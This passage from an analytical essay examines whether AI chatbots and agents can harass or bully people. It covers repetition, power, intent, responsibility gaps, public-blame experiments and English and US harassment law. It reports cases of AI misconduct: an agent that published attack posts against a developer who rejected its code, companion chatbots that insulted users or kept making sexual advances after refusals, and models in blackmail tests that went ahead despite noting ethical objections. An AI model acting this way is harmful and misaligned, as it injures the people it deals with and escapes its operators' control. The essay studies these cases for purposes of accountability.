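Arbel and colleagues call this "thick" identity and contrast it with "thin" identity, which connects an AI system's act to a human. The operator or company is often the most stable of the four candidates, because it stays the same when models, conversations and files change. But proving that someone ran the agent doesn't prove that they repeatedly insulted anyone. An operator who never read the messages may have done nothing repeatedly except decide to leave the agent on.

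### Three patterns of hostile messages

The table applies the four candidates to three patterns.

| Candidate | Ten hostile messages to one user | One hostile message to each of a thousand users | One hostile article that stays searchable |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Conversation | Repeats if all ten messages belong to it | A thousand conversations act once each | Publishes once |
| Trained model | Produces all ten | Produces all thousand, usually with no record of the others | Produces one text |
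| Persona with memory files | Repeats, even across conversations, if the files connect the messages | Repeats only if one persona with a shared memory sends them | Publishes once, but can link to the article or write another |
| Operator or company | Provides the system throughout, perhaps without knowing | Can notice the pattern from complaints and stop it | Can leave the article up after learning of it |

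The ten messages are repeated acts against one person, but if they all arrive within five minutes, they look more like an outburst than the drawn-out treatment Olweus described. The advances that some Replika users reported after refusing several times are closer to his definition. If the messages come on ten different days, in conversations with no shared memory, the user has still suffered ten times, and the only difficulty is attributing the repeated treatment to any one conversation.

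If an AI system sends one harmful message to each of a thousand users, nobody receives a second. Olweus, in *A Research Definition of Bullying*, describes a pattern "repeated over time against the same person(s)", which excludes this case. *Literature Review and Content Analysis of Bullying Assessments* instead allows repetition "across time or victims", which would cover a child who trips a different classmate every day. The system's messages count as repetition by that standard, but no user's harm accumulates, so it seems more accurate to call this a recurring fault in a product than the bullying of a thousand people. If all the messages attack women or disabled people, however, the case for repetition against a group is stronger, because the UNESCO Chair's definition covers groups as well as individuals.

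The reverse case is worse for the target. Pei and colleagues observe that a single prompt can mass-produce abuse that mimics persistent behaviour. If a thousand copies of an agent each send one insult to the same woman, she faces a campaign of abuse even though no copy has acted twice. The UNESCO Chair on Bullying and Cyberbullying does not require the same individuals to carry out each act, and Arbel and colleagues' approach would treat the copies as one agent if they pursued the same goal. It therefore makes sense to call the insults repetition under either approach.

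The hostile article is published once, against one person, but it can harm that person again whenever a new employer or colleague searches for them, without the agent doing anything more. The agent that attacked Shambaugh did slightly more than this, since it also linked to its post and wrote a second one. An operator who knows about such an article and can remove it keeps choosing to leave it online, and so is responsible for some of the later exposure, even if the agent wrote the article alone.

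### Power and the option to leave

For many chatbots, the imbalance of power is harder to establish than repetition. *Bullying and Cyberbullying in Childhood and Adolescence* distinguishes bullying from ordinary conflict by the target's reduced ability to stop what is happening. An adult insulted by a chatbot can usually close the window, and the chatbot cannot follow them to school or turn their friends against them. It may write faster and know more than the user, but neither advantage helps it continue after the user leaves.

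An agent with its own accounts can have several kinds of power over its target. Smith and colleagues list sources of power online that include technical skill, anonymity, publicity, easy access to the target and the target's lack of control over what spreads. The agent MJ Rathbun, with its public blog and anonymous operator, had most of these. Shambaugh had power of his own, since he could reject the agent's code and publish a reply. But he could not remove its post, and closing his browser would not have stopped other people from reading it. He eventually asked the operator to shut the agent down, and its GitHub account became inactive.

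Leaving also fails when an agent can write from new addresses after the target blocks it, or when a school or employer requires someone to use the system. In other cases the target can leave but would lose too much by doing so. Smith and colleagues point out that young people may be unable to avoid online abuse without giving up social media altogether. A lonely user who deletes a companion chatbot to escape its insults also loses the companion. A child who believes a chatbot's claim to be the only one who understands them, which some children in the Australian survey reported, may find it very hard to leave. *Bullying and Cyberbullying in Childhood and Adolescence* warns that telling a bullied child to ignore the behaviour can reproduce the imbalance of power, and telling a dependent user to "just close the app" could have the same effect.

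People often hold the power in these cases. The company decides whether a stop phrase works, whether the chatbot remembers a refusal and whether users can take their history elsewhere. The UNESCO Chair on Bullying and Cyberbullying also traces power to social norms, such as prejudice against disabled people. A chatbot's insult can hurt more because it repeats contempt that the user already faces elsewhere.

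Olweus's definition of bullying describes a weaker victim facing one or more people who intend the harm. If a companion chatbot develops a hostile aim during one conversation, but only its company has the power to keep the user from leaving, no single party has both the aim and the power. An agent that pursues one person from its own accounts, guided by its own notes, comes much closer to having both.

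## Wrong and blame when nobody meant harm

A falling branch can hurt someone without anyone having wronged them. A person who has been wronged has a legitimate complaint against somebody, and targets of harassment usually claim to have one. The woman whose companion chatbot called her pathetic after she failed her driving test may well be hurt, but it is less clear whether she has a legitimate complaint if no user, employee or AI system meant to distress her. Philosophers who write about harassment and discrimination among humans have explained the wrong by the wrongdoer's state of mind, the public meaning of the conduct, or its effect on the target.

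### Intent as part of the wrong

The American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote in 1881 that "even a dog distinguishes between being stumbled over and being kicked". A kick may leave the same bruise as a stumble, but it also shows that someone wanted to hurt the dog. The legal philosopher Larry Alexander similarly traced the wrong in wrongful discrimination to the wrongdoer's denial that the victim has equal moral status. On this view, what the chatbot did to the woman was like a stumble, unless it had functional intent and that intent counts as the right kind of state of mind.

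The American philosopher T. M. Scanlon (2008), in *Moral Dimensions*, separated two questions that this view combines: whether an act is permissible, and what it reveals about the person who performs it. Suppose one air raid destroys an arms factory and kills a hundred civilians nearby, while another kills a hundred civilians to terrify the rest. Scanlon argued that the value of destroying the factory may justify the first raid, but nothing comparable justifies the second. On his account, this lack of justification makes the second raid impermissible, whatever the pilots are thinking, even though the raid seems worse because of its aim.

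The pilots' reasons still affect what Scanlon calls the meaning of the act, the significance of their willingness to do it for those reasons. According to Grover's review of *Moral Dimensions*, only meaning depends on the agent's reasons, and blame depends on meaning. Scanlon says permissibility "rarely" depends on reasons, which leaves room for exceptions. He also accepts that a hostile intention can make further harm more likely.

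Given this distinction, the woman can complain about the insult without proving that anyone despised her. Whether a company may offer lonely people a chatbot that sometimes gives contemptuous replies depends on how often this happens, how much it hurts and how easily the company could prevent it. If the engineers had no reason to expect such a reply, it reveals little about their attitude to users. If they had read a hundred complaints and done nothing, the reply reveals their indifference, which she can resent even though it is not hostility.

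### What the words mean in public

In 1993 the philosopher Anita Superson proposed a definition of sexual harassment that does not depend on anyone's private thoughts. Roughly, harassment is behaviour by a member of the dominant sex towards a member of the other that expresses and perpetuates the attitude that she, or her sex, is inferior. On her definition, a remark can be harassment even if the man meant it as a compliment or the woman is not bothered by it. Carol Hay builds on Superson's work, adding that a woman must be aware of the behaviour but need not regard it as harassment. For Hay, the behaviour is harassment if it occurs because a woman has been sexually objectified.

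Deborah Hellman, a legal scholar, defends a related view of discrimination. She argues that treating people differently is wrong when it demeans some of them, that is, treats them as having lower moral worth. On her view, history and social context rather than motive determine which treatment demeans, because motive is a fact about the person who acts, not about how that person treats others. Hellman also thinks that demeaning someone takes a degree of power or status. For example, a manager can demean a cleaner by telling her to use the back door, but she could hardly demean him by telling him to do the same.

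These accounts seem well suited to machines because they don't require a hostile mind. But Superson's harasser belongs to a dominant sex, and a chatbot does not. Hay's account seems to require that the harasser objectify someone, and it is doubtful that a chatbot does. A defender of Hay could reply that the model learned its sexual advances from human writing that objectifies women. That gives the advances the right kind of origin, though a distant one. Hellman's account is the easiest to extend to machines, since social conventions can give a sentence a demeaning meaning no matter who or what produced it.

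All three philosophers' accounts concern contempt for a group, so they do not obviously cover the word "pathetic". They would apply much better if the chatbot had told the woman that women can't drive.

It is still unclear whether a sentence can demean anyone without a speaker behind it. *Asymmetric Communication* (2026) describes an argument, drawing on Hannah Arendt and P. F. Strawson, that authorship requires accountability and that language models are capable of neither. If that is right, the chatbot's insult has no author, unless a human who put it in front of the woman counts as one.

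Suppose waves leave marks on a beach that happen to spell an insult. Nobody has demeaned the walker who finds them. Now suppose a parrot learned a racial slur from a previous owner, and a shopkeeper who knows this keeps it by the door, where it screeches the slur at Black customers. The parrot isn't asserting anything, but the customers have good reason to complain about how the shop treats them.

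A companion chatbot is more like the parrot than the waves, because a company chose to put it in front of users, gave it a name and a friendly manner, and invited them to treat its words as addressed to them. So words without a speaker can demean someone when a party with some standing presents them as its way of dealing with that person. The case for this is strongest when the chatbot acts for an institution, such as an employer whose recruitment chatbot tells an applicant that women rarely last in the job. It is weakest when the company doesn't know its chatbot says such things, just as a shopkeeper who has never heard the parrot speak has not yet shown contempt for anyone.

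### Slights that add up

The psychiatrist Chester Pierce coined "microaggressions" in 1970 for the small put-downs that Black Americans receive from white Americans. Later definitions explicitly include unintended slights. A stranger who asks a woman where she is "really" from may be curious and friendly, but she may have heard the question every week for twenty years. If the wrong lies in the accumulated effect, the stranger's friendliness does not remove it.

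The philosophers Jan Crosthwaite and Graham Priest apply similar reasoning to sexual harassment. They define it by its typical effect, which is to make members of a subordinate gender group experience their powerlessness as members of that group. On their definition, the intentions of the person responsible are irrelevant.

An AI system can easily meet a test that depends only on effects. Participants in Pei and colleagues' experiment rated abuse written by a language model as at least as harmful as abuse written by humans. But effects alone can't distinguish a wrong from a misfortune or from justified criticism. Honest criticism of a novelist's manuscript may hurt the novelist far more than the insult "You're pathetic". To explain why only the insult wrongs its target, an effect-based account has to add that somebody ought to have prevented that kind of harm.

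Effects also depend partly on intent. *The Aversive Racism Theory of Cultural Appropriation* describes an experiment in which about 330 Black and white participants judged how harmful an act was after receiving different information about the actor's intent. The average harm rating was 4.49 when the intent was negative, 2.99 when participants had no information about intent and 2.32 when it was positive. Setting other factors aside, intent accounted for about 21% of the variation in the ratings. Participants were judging someone else's act, so the ratings don't measure how much a target suffers. They suggest that an insult could seem less harmful to people who learn that nobody meant it, which fits Shambaugh's remark that knowing the author was an AI agent kept him from being frightened.

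When slights come from many strangers, each stranger does very little. A chatbot company, however, can count the complaints and change the product. The most plausible view is therefore that the woman can be wronged without anyone intending it, because the company exposed her to contempt it should have prevented. If the company had taken every reasonable precaution and the reply was a freak event, her case would be closer to that of the person under the falling branch.

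### The responsibility gap

Even if someone has been wronged, it may be unfair to blame any particular person. The philosopher Andreas Matthias raised this problem in 2004 for machines that learn. *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions* (Kneer and Christen, 2024) traces the argument to the principle that people are to blame only for what they can control. A careful driver whose wheel comes off without warning is not to blame for the crash. Matthias thought that the makers and users of a learning machine can be in the same position, because its behaviour changes over time and is hard to predict. Since it seems senseless to blame the machine, nobody is left to blame, a situation philosophers call a responsibility gap.

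In the best-known example, from Robert Sparrow (2007), an autonomous aircraft deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons. It has not malfunctioned, and it has its own reasons, perhaps that guarding prisoners would take too many resources. Sparrow argued that blaming the programmer or the commanding officer would be like blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home. He also held that the aircraft cannot be responsible, because responsibility requires the possibility of punishment and a machine can't suffer. In a passage that Danaher (2017) quotes in *How to Plug the Robot Responsibility Gap*, Sparrow concedes that an army could simply insist on holding the officer responsible. Officers would then sometimes have to answer for actions they couldn't control.

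*Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) extends the argument to chatbots that people use for advice. Researchers, designers, service providers, platform owners, regulators and users all have some influence, but none controls a particular reply, so each can point to the system's complexity and play down their own responsibility. The problem could be worse with agents. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) discusses AI systems that cause harm and have no identifiable owner, for example because they have kept running after their owner has gone. Shambaugh's case came close, since the operator of MJ Rathbun was anonymous and came forward voluntarily.

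In *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap*, the legal philosopher John Danaher describes situations where people want to punish someone but nobody deserves it. Kneer and Christen summarize the dangers he sees in this. People may blame an engineer who took every precaution, or companies may encourage them to blame the machine. People may also lose trust in the law if their desire for punishment often goes unsatisfied.

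### Whether the gap is real or harmful

The argument is weakest where it moves from a lack of control over one reply to a lack of control over the risk. The owner of a bad-tempered dog does not know whom it will bite, but knows that letting it loose in a playground is dangerous. Similarly, a company can know that some replies will be cruel without predicting the word "pathetic". *In the loop, out of sync* (2026) reports that Köhler and colleagues argue that ordinary standards of negligence and recklessness cover the vast majority of supposed gaps. Defenders of the gap answer that learning systems are unpredictable in principle, but they accept that humans can prevent gaps by keeping meaningful control.

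In a 2021 article, Daniel Tigard denied that technology creates a responsibility gap. He described holding someone responsible as a flexible practice that can adapt to new kinds of machine. In 2022, Peter Königs challenged those who believe in the gap to explain more precisely when it arises and why anyone should worry about it if it does. He thought the main fears, about its social consequences and the rules of war, were exaggerated.

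Negligence can make someone blameworthy without making them guilty of an intentional wrong such as harassment. A driver who kills a pedestrian while texting is to blame for the death but is not a murderer. If Rathbun's operator told the truth, the operator could likewise be blamed for carelessly letting an agent write to strangers without reading what it sent, but this does not show that the operator meant to humiliate Shambaugh. Someone can therefore be to blame in every case, even though in some cases nobody is guilty of the intentional wrong.

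Königs's second challenge is persuasive here. If the operator apologises, takes the post down and repairs the damage, it is hard to see what Shambaugh would gain from learning that somebody had also hated him. The gap does more harm when nobody can find an agent's owner, because there may be no one to remove the post.

### What a system would need in order to be blamed

Some philosophers would close the gap by blaming the system. *Asymmetric Communication* describes one camp that thinks an AI system could be a moral agent if its organisation were complex enough and it were capable of rationality, interaction and moral judgment. A second camp argues that current systems lack consciousness, moral understanding or intentionality, or cannot act for reasons. Whether blame makes sense depends mainly on whether a system can understand moral reasons, control its behaviour in light of them, and respond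 to blame.

A system can act in line with a reason without understanding it. If a chatbot comforts a crying user only because comforting replies scored well in training, it acts as a kind person would, but not because the user is distressed. The models in Anthropic's blackmail tests wrote down the ethical objections before going ahead with the blackmail, so they could at least represent moral reasons. A sceptic can reply that they had learned how people write about ethics and did not grasp why blackmail is wrong.

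*Why Sampling Is Not Choosing* (2026) argues that language models lack the control that responsibility requires. On this account, a responsible agent must be able to make commitments and be the author of its acts, and a system that produces text by drawing each piece from a set of probabilities can do neither. Because the argument relies heavily on a description of the mechanism, it risks what Millière and Buckner call the redescription fallacy, as does the claim that a language model only predicts the next word.

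Testing whether reasons change what the system does is more informative. An investigator could rerun the conversation about the driving test and add that the woman has been crying for an hour. If the chatbot reliably stops insulting her, it can respond to a reason against cruelty, and in that sense it has some control over its cruelty. If the insult appears in one run out of fifty and nothing in the conversation explains it, it looks more like a slip of the tongue.

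Responding to blame is the hardest condition for current systems to meet. Guilt usually gives people a motive to make amends. Rathbun apologised, but its attack post stayed online. Feelings may not be essential, though, because people also blame corporations, which do not obviously feel guilt. A corporation can respond by paying compensation and changing its rules. An agent with notes that persist between sessions could do something similar by deleting the post, recording why it was wrong and following that lesson later.

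The best candidate for blame is an agent that remembers what it did and changes course when someone objects. A chatbot that forgets the conversation cannot do this. Its developer can retrain it, as Anthropic did after its blackmail tests, but then it is the developer who responds to the fault. Philosophers who think that blame requires consciousness or the capacity to suffer would still deny that an agent with memory can be blamed.

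### How people judge machines

Ordinary people are more willing than most philosophers to blame machines. Their judgments affect whom the public holds to account, but they can't establish that a machine deserves blame.

*How Humans Judge Machines* (Hidalgo, Orghian and colleagues, 2021) reports the largest set of experiments. The researchers randomly assigned 5,904 people in the United States to read about an act by a human or the same act by a machine, with about 150 to 200 people in each condition. The scenarios closest to harassment involve offensive content, such as an advertisement that caused outrage and a blasphemous comedy sketch. Participants generally saw the human's act as more intentional, but mostly judged the human and the AI system about equally on moral grounds. When an AI system had made the content, they assigned more responsibility to the company that used it.

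Hidalgo and colleagues then combined more than 27,000 responses from many scenarios in a statistical model. Participants had rated how harmful, intentional and wrong each act was, and the researchers put the ratings on scales from 0 to 1. In the model, the wrongness of an act rises or falls with

B₁ × harm + B₂ × intention + B₃ × harm × intention.

The third term allows intention to matter more when the harm is greater. These are the estimates after allowing for differences between individual participants:

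| Who acted | Harm (B₁) | Intention (B₂) | Harm × intention (B₃) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Machine | 0.368 | −0.156 | 0.354 |
| Human | 0.208 | −0.142 | 0.540 |

When participants see an act as extremely harmful, going from no perceived intention to full intention adds 0.40 to its judged wrongness if a human did it (0.540 − 0.142) and 0.20 if a machine did. When an act seems wholly unintentional, going from no harm to extreme harm adds 0.21 for a human and 0.37 for a machine. Intention therefore still counts for machines, but only about half as much as for humans. This is a milder conclusion than Hidalgo and colleagues' summary that people judge humans by their intentions and machines by their outcomes.

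The model also treats harm and intention as fixed inputs, although participants rated both differently depending on whether a human or a machine had acted. Hidalgo and colleagues call this a "heroic assumption", meaning one that even the people who make it consider untrue.

Stuart and Kneer (2021), in *Guilty Artificial Minds*, avoided that problem by stating what the agent knew. Their 513 American participants read about Jarvis, who spread a fertiliser that polluted the groundwater. Depending on the version, Jarvis was a human employee, a company or a robot that made its own decisions. Jarvis either knew about the pollution or did not, and either many people became ill or heavy rain prevented any harm.

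Knowledge affected judgments far more than the outcome did, for the robot as well as for the human and the company. With the other factors set aside, knowledge accounted for about 19% of the variation in judgments of wrongness and 22% in judgments of blame, while the outcome accounted for about 2% and 0.2%. Participants attributed knowledge to the robot about as readily as to the human and the company, and they did not switch to saying that it merely "had information" when the researchers offered that wording.

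In both versions where people became ill, participants blamed the robot less than the human or the company. They also blamed it less than when nobody became ill. The second difference was only just statistically significant when the robot knew about the pollution, and not significant when it didn't. Stuart and Kneer suggest that serious harm may make people look for a human who is really responsible.

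The two studies conflict on whether people judge machines mainly by outcomes. Stuart and Kneer's experiment is better evidence of what causes these judgments, because the researchers controlled what Jarvis knew and what happened. But it used a single scenario and varied knowledge, while Hidalgo and colleagues measured perceived intention across dozens of scenarios. Stuart and Kneer's participants did not generally think that Jarvis wanted to pollute the water, so the experiment is closer to a test of oblique intent than of malice.

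Kneer and Christen tested Sparrow's example on 307 people in the United States, Japan and Germany. Participants judged the bombing about equally wrong whether the pilot was human or an AI system. They held the AI pilot less responsible than the human one, by 0.62 standard deviations in the United States, 0.80 in Japan and 1.22 in Germany, though the American and German averages for the AI pilot were still above the middle of the scale. They held the commander more responsible when the pilot was an AI system, and the total responsibility they assigned to pilot and commander did not differ significantly between the two cases. These results fit Danaher's prediction that people still want somebody to blame when a machine does the harm.

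*Who's to Blame?* (Meier, Wylie and Laham, 2025) reports three more recent studies comparing blame for humans and machines. Blame depended on whether an agent had broken a norm, and this effect did not differ between humans and machines. These results don't support a simple rule that intentions matter for humans and outcomes for machines. The studies also found that when participants blamed one party more, they blamed the other less.

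Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, varied who had chosen the harmful act. About 160 British and American participants read about an AI system that hacked into bank accounts, and rated the blame from 0 to 100:

| Who chose what | Blame for the AI system | Blame for the user |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The user asked it to make money by hacking | 47.4 | 86.7 |
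| The user asked it to make money, and it chose hacking | 73.7 | 49.7 |
| It chose both the goal and the hacking | 73.2 | 49.4 |

Participants mainly blamed whichever party had chosen the crime, which matches the distinction between abuse that a user directs and abuse that a system starts. In another version, Carro and Lagnado swapped the roles so that an AI system gave the instruction and a human did the hacking. Participants consistently judged the human to be more of a cause than an AI system that had done the same thing. Adding the developer to the story made participants see the user, but not the AI system, as less of a cause.

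Human supervision also affects how people assign responsibility. In the first experiment in *In the loop, out of sync*, 260 people judged a case in which a hospital AI system wrongly gave a patient low priority and the patient then died. Their responsibility ratings were similar whether a nurse had to approve each decision or could only step in when necessary. When the system ran without human involvement, ratings for the nurse changed by more than 1.39 standard deviations, while ratings for the AI system hardly changed.

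These experiments concern pollution, war, theft and medicine, and people may react differently to insults. People also disagree about whether a machine can be blamed at all, and *Blaming Humans and Machines* (2023) found that their existing view on this shapes their judgments. In *The impact of action descriptions on attribution of moral responsibility towards robots*, participants' judgments also changed when the researchers removed descriptions of mental states and clarified the question about responsibility. The words "took revenge" in a headline about an agent could therefore influence readers' judgments before they read the evidence.

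Blame can also spread to systems that had nothing to do with the harm. *The AI Double Standard* (2024) found that one AI system's immoral act lowered people's moral judgments of AI systems in general, whereas one human's immoral act did not affect their judgments of humans in general.

Joo's *It's the AI's fault, not mine* (2024) used scenarios based on real incidents, including one in which an AI system showed discriminatory attitudes towards disabled people. The first study had 180 participants. According to Carro and Lagnado, Joo found that people who saw more of a mind in an AI system blamed it more and held the human involved less accountable. If the same is true of companion chatbots, a company that markets one as a friend with feelings may escape some of the blame when the chatbot sends cruel messages.

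## What harassment law requires of the harasser's mind

A court decides a harassment case by applying the words of a particular law, not public opinion about who deserves blame. "Harassment" names several legal wrongs with different mental elements. The table orders seven rules roughly from the most to the least demanding.

| Rule | Mental element | Can one act be enough? | Possible result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
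| US federal cyberstalking statute | Intent to kill, injure, harass or intimidate | No | Prison |
| US prosecutions for threats, after *Counterman v. Colorado* | At least recklessness about how the words will come across | Yes | Usually prison |
| Protection from Harassment Act 1997, England and Wales | Knowledge, or information from which a reasonable person would have known | No | Up to six months in prison, or damages |
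| Equality Act 2010, Great Britain | None, if the conduct had a harassing effect | Yes | Damages |
| US workplace discrimination law | None fixed for the harasser, but often carelessness by the employer | Only if it is severe | Damages |
| US debt-collection statute | None under the general rule | Yes | Damages |
| International Labour Organization (ILO) Convention 190 | None | Yes | Duties on governments |

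Nobody can sue or prosecute software under any of these rules. A case about messages from an AI system therefore depends on finding a person or organisation that meets the rule, which is easier when the rule requires less knowledge or intent.

### Intent and recklessness in American criminal law

The federal cyberstalking statute, reproduced in WomensLaw's *18 U.S.C. § 2261A. Stalking*, applies to people who act "with the intent to kill, injure, harass, intimidate" or spy on someone for one of those purposes. It covers them only if they use the mail, the internet or a similar channel for a course of conduct, which federal law defines as two or more acts "evidencing a continuity of purpose". The conduct must also make the target reasonably fear death or serious injury, or be of a kind that causes substantial emotional distress.

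Suppose a man tells an AI agent to send his former wife insults every night. A prosecutor can prove his intent from the instruction, even though he wrote none of the insults. Stewart's *Artificial Intelligence and Stalking and Harassment* reports that a new North Dakota law explicitly forbids individuals to use an AI-powered robot to stalk or harass anyone.

If nobody asked for the insults, the prosecution would probably fail for lack of intent. The federal statute applies to "whoever" does these things, which in federal law covers individuals and organisations such as companies. Using the kind of test that Ward and colleagues propose, a jury might find that an agent had functional intent because it pursued the woman's distress as a means to its goal, but nobody can charge the agent with a crime. If MJ Rathbun's operator really did not order the attack on Scott Shambaugh or read it first,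 the operator had no intent to harass him when the post appeared. An operator who finds out about an attack and keeps the agent running to torment the target could still have the required intent for everything the agent sends afterwards.

Prosecutions for threats require only recklessness. Colorado's stalking law, quoted by U.S. Courts, covers repeated communication in "a manner that would cause a reasonable person to suffer serious emotional distress", if it does cause such distress. This wording describes the effect on the recipient. But when the state prosecutes someone for a threat, the constitutional protection of free speech, under *Counterman*, also requires it to prove that the speaker was reckless, meaning that he "consciously disregarded a substantial risk that his communications would be viewed as threatening violence".

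An operator could meet this test by running an agent again, unchanged, after seeing its earlier messages terrify someone. An operator who never looked at the messages would have a defence unless the prosecutor could show that the operator suspected what they contained, because negligence would not be enough. The prosecutor would also have to persuade the court that the agent's messages were the operator's communications.

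The recklessness test is harder to apply to a company whose chatbot talks to millions of people. Suppose one reply in ten million reads as a threat of violence and the chatbot sends a billion replies a day. The company can be confident that about a hundred replies a day will read as threats, even though any particular reply is very unlikely to. Whether the risk is "substantial" depends on whether a court considers the single reply or the whole service. The Supreme Court had no reason to settle this, because Billy Counterman had sent all his messages to one woman.

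### What a reasonable person would have known

Under English law, a person can commit harassment without knowing it. Section 1 of the Protection from Harassment Act 1997 forbids a course of conduct that amounts to harassment if the person pursuing it "knows or ought to know" that it does. A person ought to know this if "a reasonable person in possession of the same information" would think the conduct amounted to harassment. The "ought to know" standard corresponds roughly to negligence.

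Under the Protection from Harassment Act 1997, a course of conduct against one person must involve conduct on at least two occasions. The Act says that harassing someone "includes" alarming or distressing them, but it doesn't fully define harassment. In *Majrowski v Guy's and St Thomas' NHS Trust* (2006), Lord Nicholls said that courts should separate harassment from everyday irritation by looking for conduct that is "oppressive and unacceptable" and grave enough to be a crime. Baroness Hale added that conduct can be harassment even if it causes no distress.

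Harassment under the Act is both a crime and a civil wrong. A prosecutor must prove the elements beyond reasonable doubt, while a victim who sues only has to show that the same elements are more likely than not. Section 4, *Putting people in fear of violence*, creates a more serious offence for a course of conduct that makes someone fear violence on at least two occasions. It also uses the words "knows or ought to know".

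The test applies even to people who cannot understand what they are doing to the victim. In *R v Colohan* (2001), a man with schizophrenia sent threatening letters to his Member of Parliament. His lawyers argued that the jury should have imagined a reasonable person with the same illness. The Court of Appeal disagreed, because the Act exists to protect victims and many harassers are mentally ill. An AI system that doesn't understand its insults resembles this man in one respect, but he was a person whom the state could prosecute.

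The two-occasion rule excludes many insults from chatbots. The woman whose chatbot called her pathetic received one insult, so her claim would fail even if the company knew about it. The main rule also would not apply if the chatbot insulted a thousand users once each. A later subsection does cover one act of harassment against each of two or more people, but unlike the main rule, it requires proof that the harasser intends to persuade someone to do something they need not do, or not to do something they are entitled to do.

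That subsection might better fit the complaints that Replika sent unrequested sexual images and then an invitation to subscribe. If a company's employees designed such a sequence, they intended to persuade people to buy something they had no obligation to buy. A claimant in England would still have to show that the images were grave enough to be harassment and that the company at least ought to have known that they were.

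### Ferguson v British Gas

The most useful English case on automated harassment is *Ferguson v British Gas Trading Ltd* (2009). British Gas asked the courts to strike out Lisa Ferguson's claim (end it before trial), arguing that it could not succeed. The judges therefore had to assume she could prove everything she alleged.

Ferguson, a self-employed property investor, switched from British Gas to npower on 25 May 2006. On 21 August, British Gas billed her £236.40 for a period ending in mid-July. It then sent a reminder and a threat to disconnect her gas, although she had told the company that the account was closed. In October she paid a £158.23 bill for the weeks before she switched, and British Gas confirmed in writing that her account was paid in full.

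In November British Gas sent her a new bill for £253.31, nearly all of it for the months after she had left. In a letter dated Christmas Day, it threatened her with disconnection and a bad credit rating. On 2 January 2007 its Head of Debt wrote that legal action was under way, that British Gas would cut off her gas on or after 29 January, and that it would report her to a credit reference agency within ten days. A week later British Gas apologised, but the same day it issued two bills for 28 pence each, one of them marked "final bill". On 18 January it billed her for £253.31 again. The chairman did not answer either of her two letters.

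Ferguson claimed £5,000 for distress and £5,000 for lost time and expenses. If she had lost the appeal, she would probably have had to pay British Gas's appeal costs of £20,368.75. She said the company should "not simply blame information technology".

According to Nearly Legal's *The Gas Man Cometh* (2009), British Gas argued that its letters were not serious enough to be criminal, that Ferguson knew the threats in them were unjustified, and that a computer had sent them automatically. It also argued that she could not sue a company for harassment without identifying a particular person who had the required knowledge.

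Lord Justice Jacob agreed that harassment must be grave, but thought that a jury or magistrates could reasonably find these letters oppressive and unacceptable. He called the argument about unjustified threats "absurd", since victims of harassment almost always know that it is unjustified. He answered the argument about the computer by saying that "real people are responsible for programming and entering material into the computer". British Gas's system had at least allowed the letters to go out, and a real person had to read them. Jacob wrote that the system must at times have seemed like "a monster machine out of control", and that Ferguson had no way of knowing whether it would carry out its mistaken threats.

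Jacob treated the letters as British Gas's conduct because the company ran the system and its people programmed it. He did not attribute any intention to the computer. A chatbot company could reply that its engineers write no rule that produces a particular insult. The billing system, by contrast, presumably followed rules that people had written. That difference would matter more if British Gas had wanted to send Ferguson false demands, but her case was that it kept sending them by mistake after she complained. A chatbot company can also ignore complaints about messages that nobody there chose.

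### What a company knows

British Gas relied on *Tesco v Nattrass*, a 1971 decision about a misleading poster in a supermarket. The House of Lords had treated the store manager as separate from Tesco because he was not the company's "directing mind", meaning someone senior enough for the law to treat their mind as the company's. British Gas argued that Ferguson had to identify such a person, or an employee for whose harassment the company was vicariously liable. Vicarious liability makes one party legally responsible for another's wrong, such as an employer for an employee's.

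Jacob replied that the decision depended on a different Act, which gave companies a defence if they had taken reasonable precautions. The harassment Act has no such defence and none for "accidental" harassment. He preferred a later case in which Tesco had sold an 18-rated video to a 14-year-old. Tesco could not defend itself by saying that its managers knew nothing about the customer, because the court looked to the knowledge of the employee at the till. One judge in that case could not believe that Parliament meant to convict a lone shopkeeper and acquit a large company for the same sale.

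Jacob's views on what British Gas knew were provisional, because the lawyers had not fully argued the point. He thought a company probably knows whatever its employees know, even if senior managers have never heard of the customer. Proving that British Gas knew the letters amounted to harassment would be harder, and might depend on how often such things happened and whether managers had decided to tolerate them. But Ferguson could succeed without proving any of this. Under the ought-to-know test, the court would ask whether a reasonable person who had all the letters and all her replies would see harassment. The sender's "private reasons or excuses" would be irrelevant, and Jacob doubted that a company could defend itself by saying one department did not know what another was doing.

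Lord Justice Lloyd agreed that the claim should go ahead. He noted that the reasonable person is assumed to have the same information as whoever is responsible for the conduct, so a court must decide who that is before applying the test. He expected the answer to depend on whether the Act attributes everything done in the course of a business to the business as a whole. Lord Justice Sedley said that a large corporation can be legally responsible for the mistakes of its computerised debt-recovery system and of the people who program and operate it.

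Lloyd's point would probably decide a claim about an AI system. Suppose a companion chatbot keeps making sexual advances after a user has typed "stop" on five different days. If the advances are the company's conduct and the conversation is on its servers, then on Jacob's view the reasonable person would know about all five refusals, whether or not any employee had read them, and the company would struggle to argue that it could not have known. If a developer publishes a model for anyone to download and someone else runs it, the developer receives neither the messages nor the refusals. A claim against the developer would then probably fail on both attribution and knowledge.

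An agent's operator falls between the two. If Rathbun had attacked someone in England on several days, its operator would have had access to every post. A court would have to decide whether unread text on the operator's machine counts as information they possess. Jacob's refusal to accept a defence of incompetence suggests it might, but he was discussing a company whose staff had received letters and phone calls.

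### The case since 2009

The Court of Appeal decided only that Ferguson's claim could go to trial. British Gas then settled for an undisclosed sum, according to Pinsent Masons' *Debt collection can be harassment*, so no court found that it had harassed her. 5RB's *Ferguson v British Gas Trading Ltd* concludes from the decision that automatically generated material can create liability and that a claimant need not identify a directing mind. The first conclusion is well supported, since all three judges rejected the computer argument, but the second rests partly on views that Jacob called provisional. Dyke argued in *Dangerous minds* that the directing-mind defence had survived *Ferguson* and that whether it applies depends on the statute.

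Later courts have found companies liable for relentless contact. In *Roberts v Bank of Scotland* (2013), described in Information Rights and Wrongs' *Bank-bashing by the Court of Appeal*, a bank called a customer 547 times in little more than a year after she slightly exceeded her overdraft. She repeatedly asked it to stop, but it told her that the calls would continue. The Court of Appeal upheld an award of £7,500 and said that the bank "must have been perfectly well aware" of its calls. Unlike *Ferguson*, this was a finding of liability, but call-centre staff were on the line, so the judges did not have to consider a caller without a mind.

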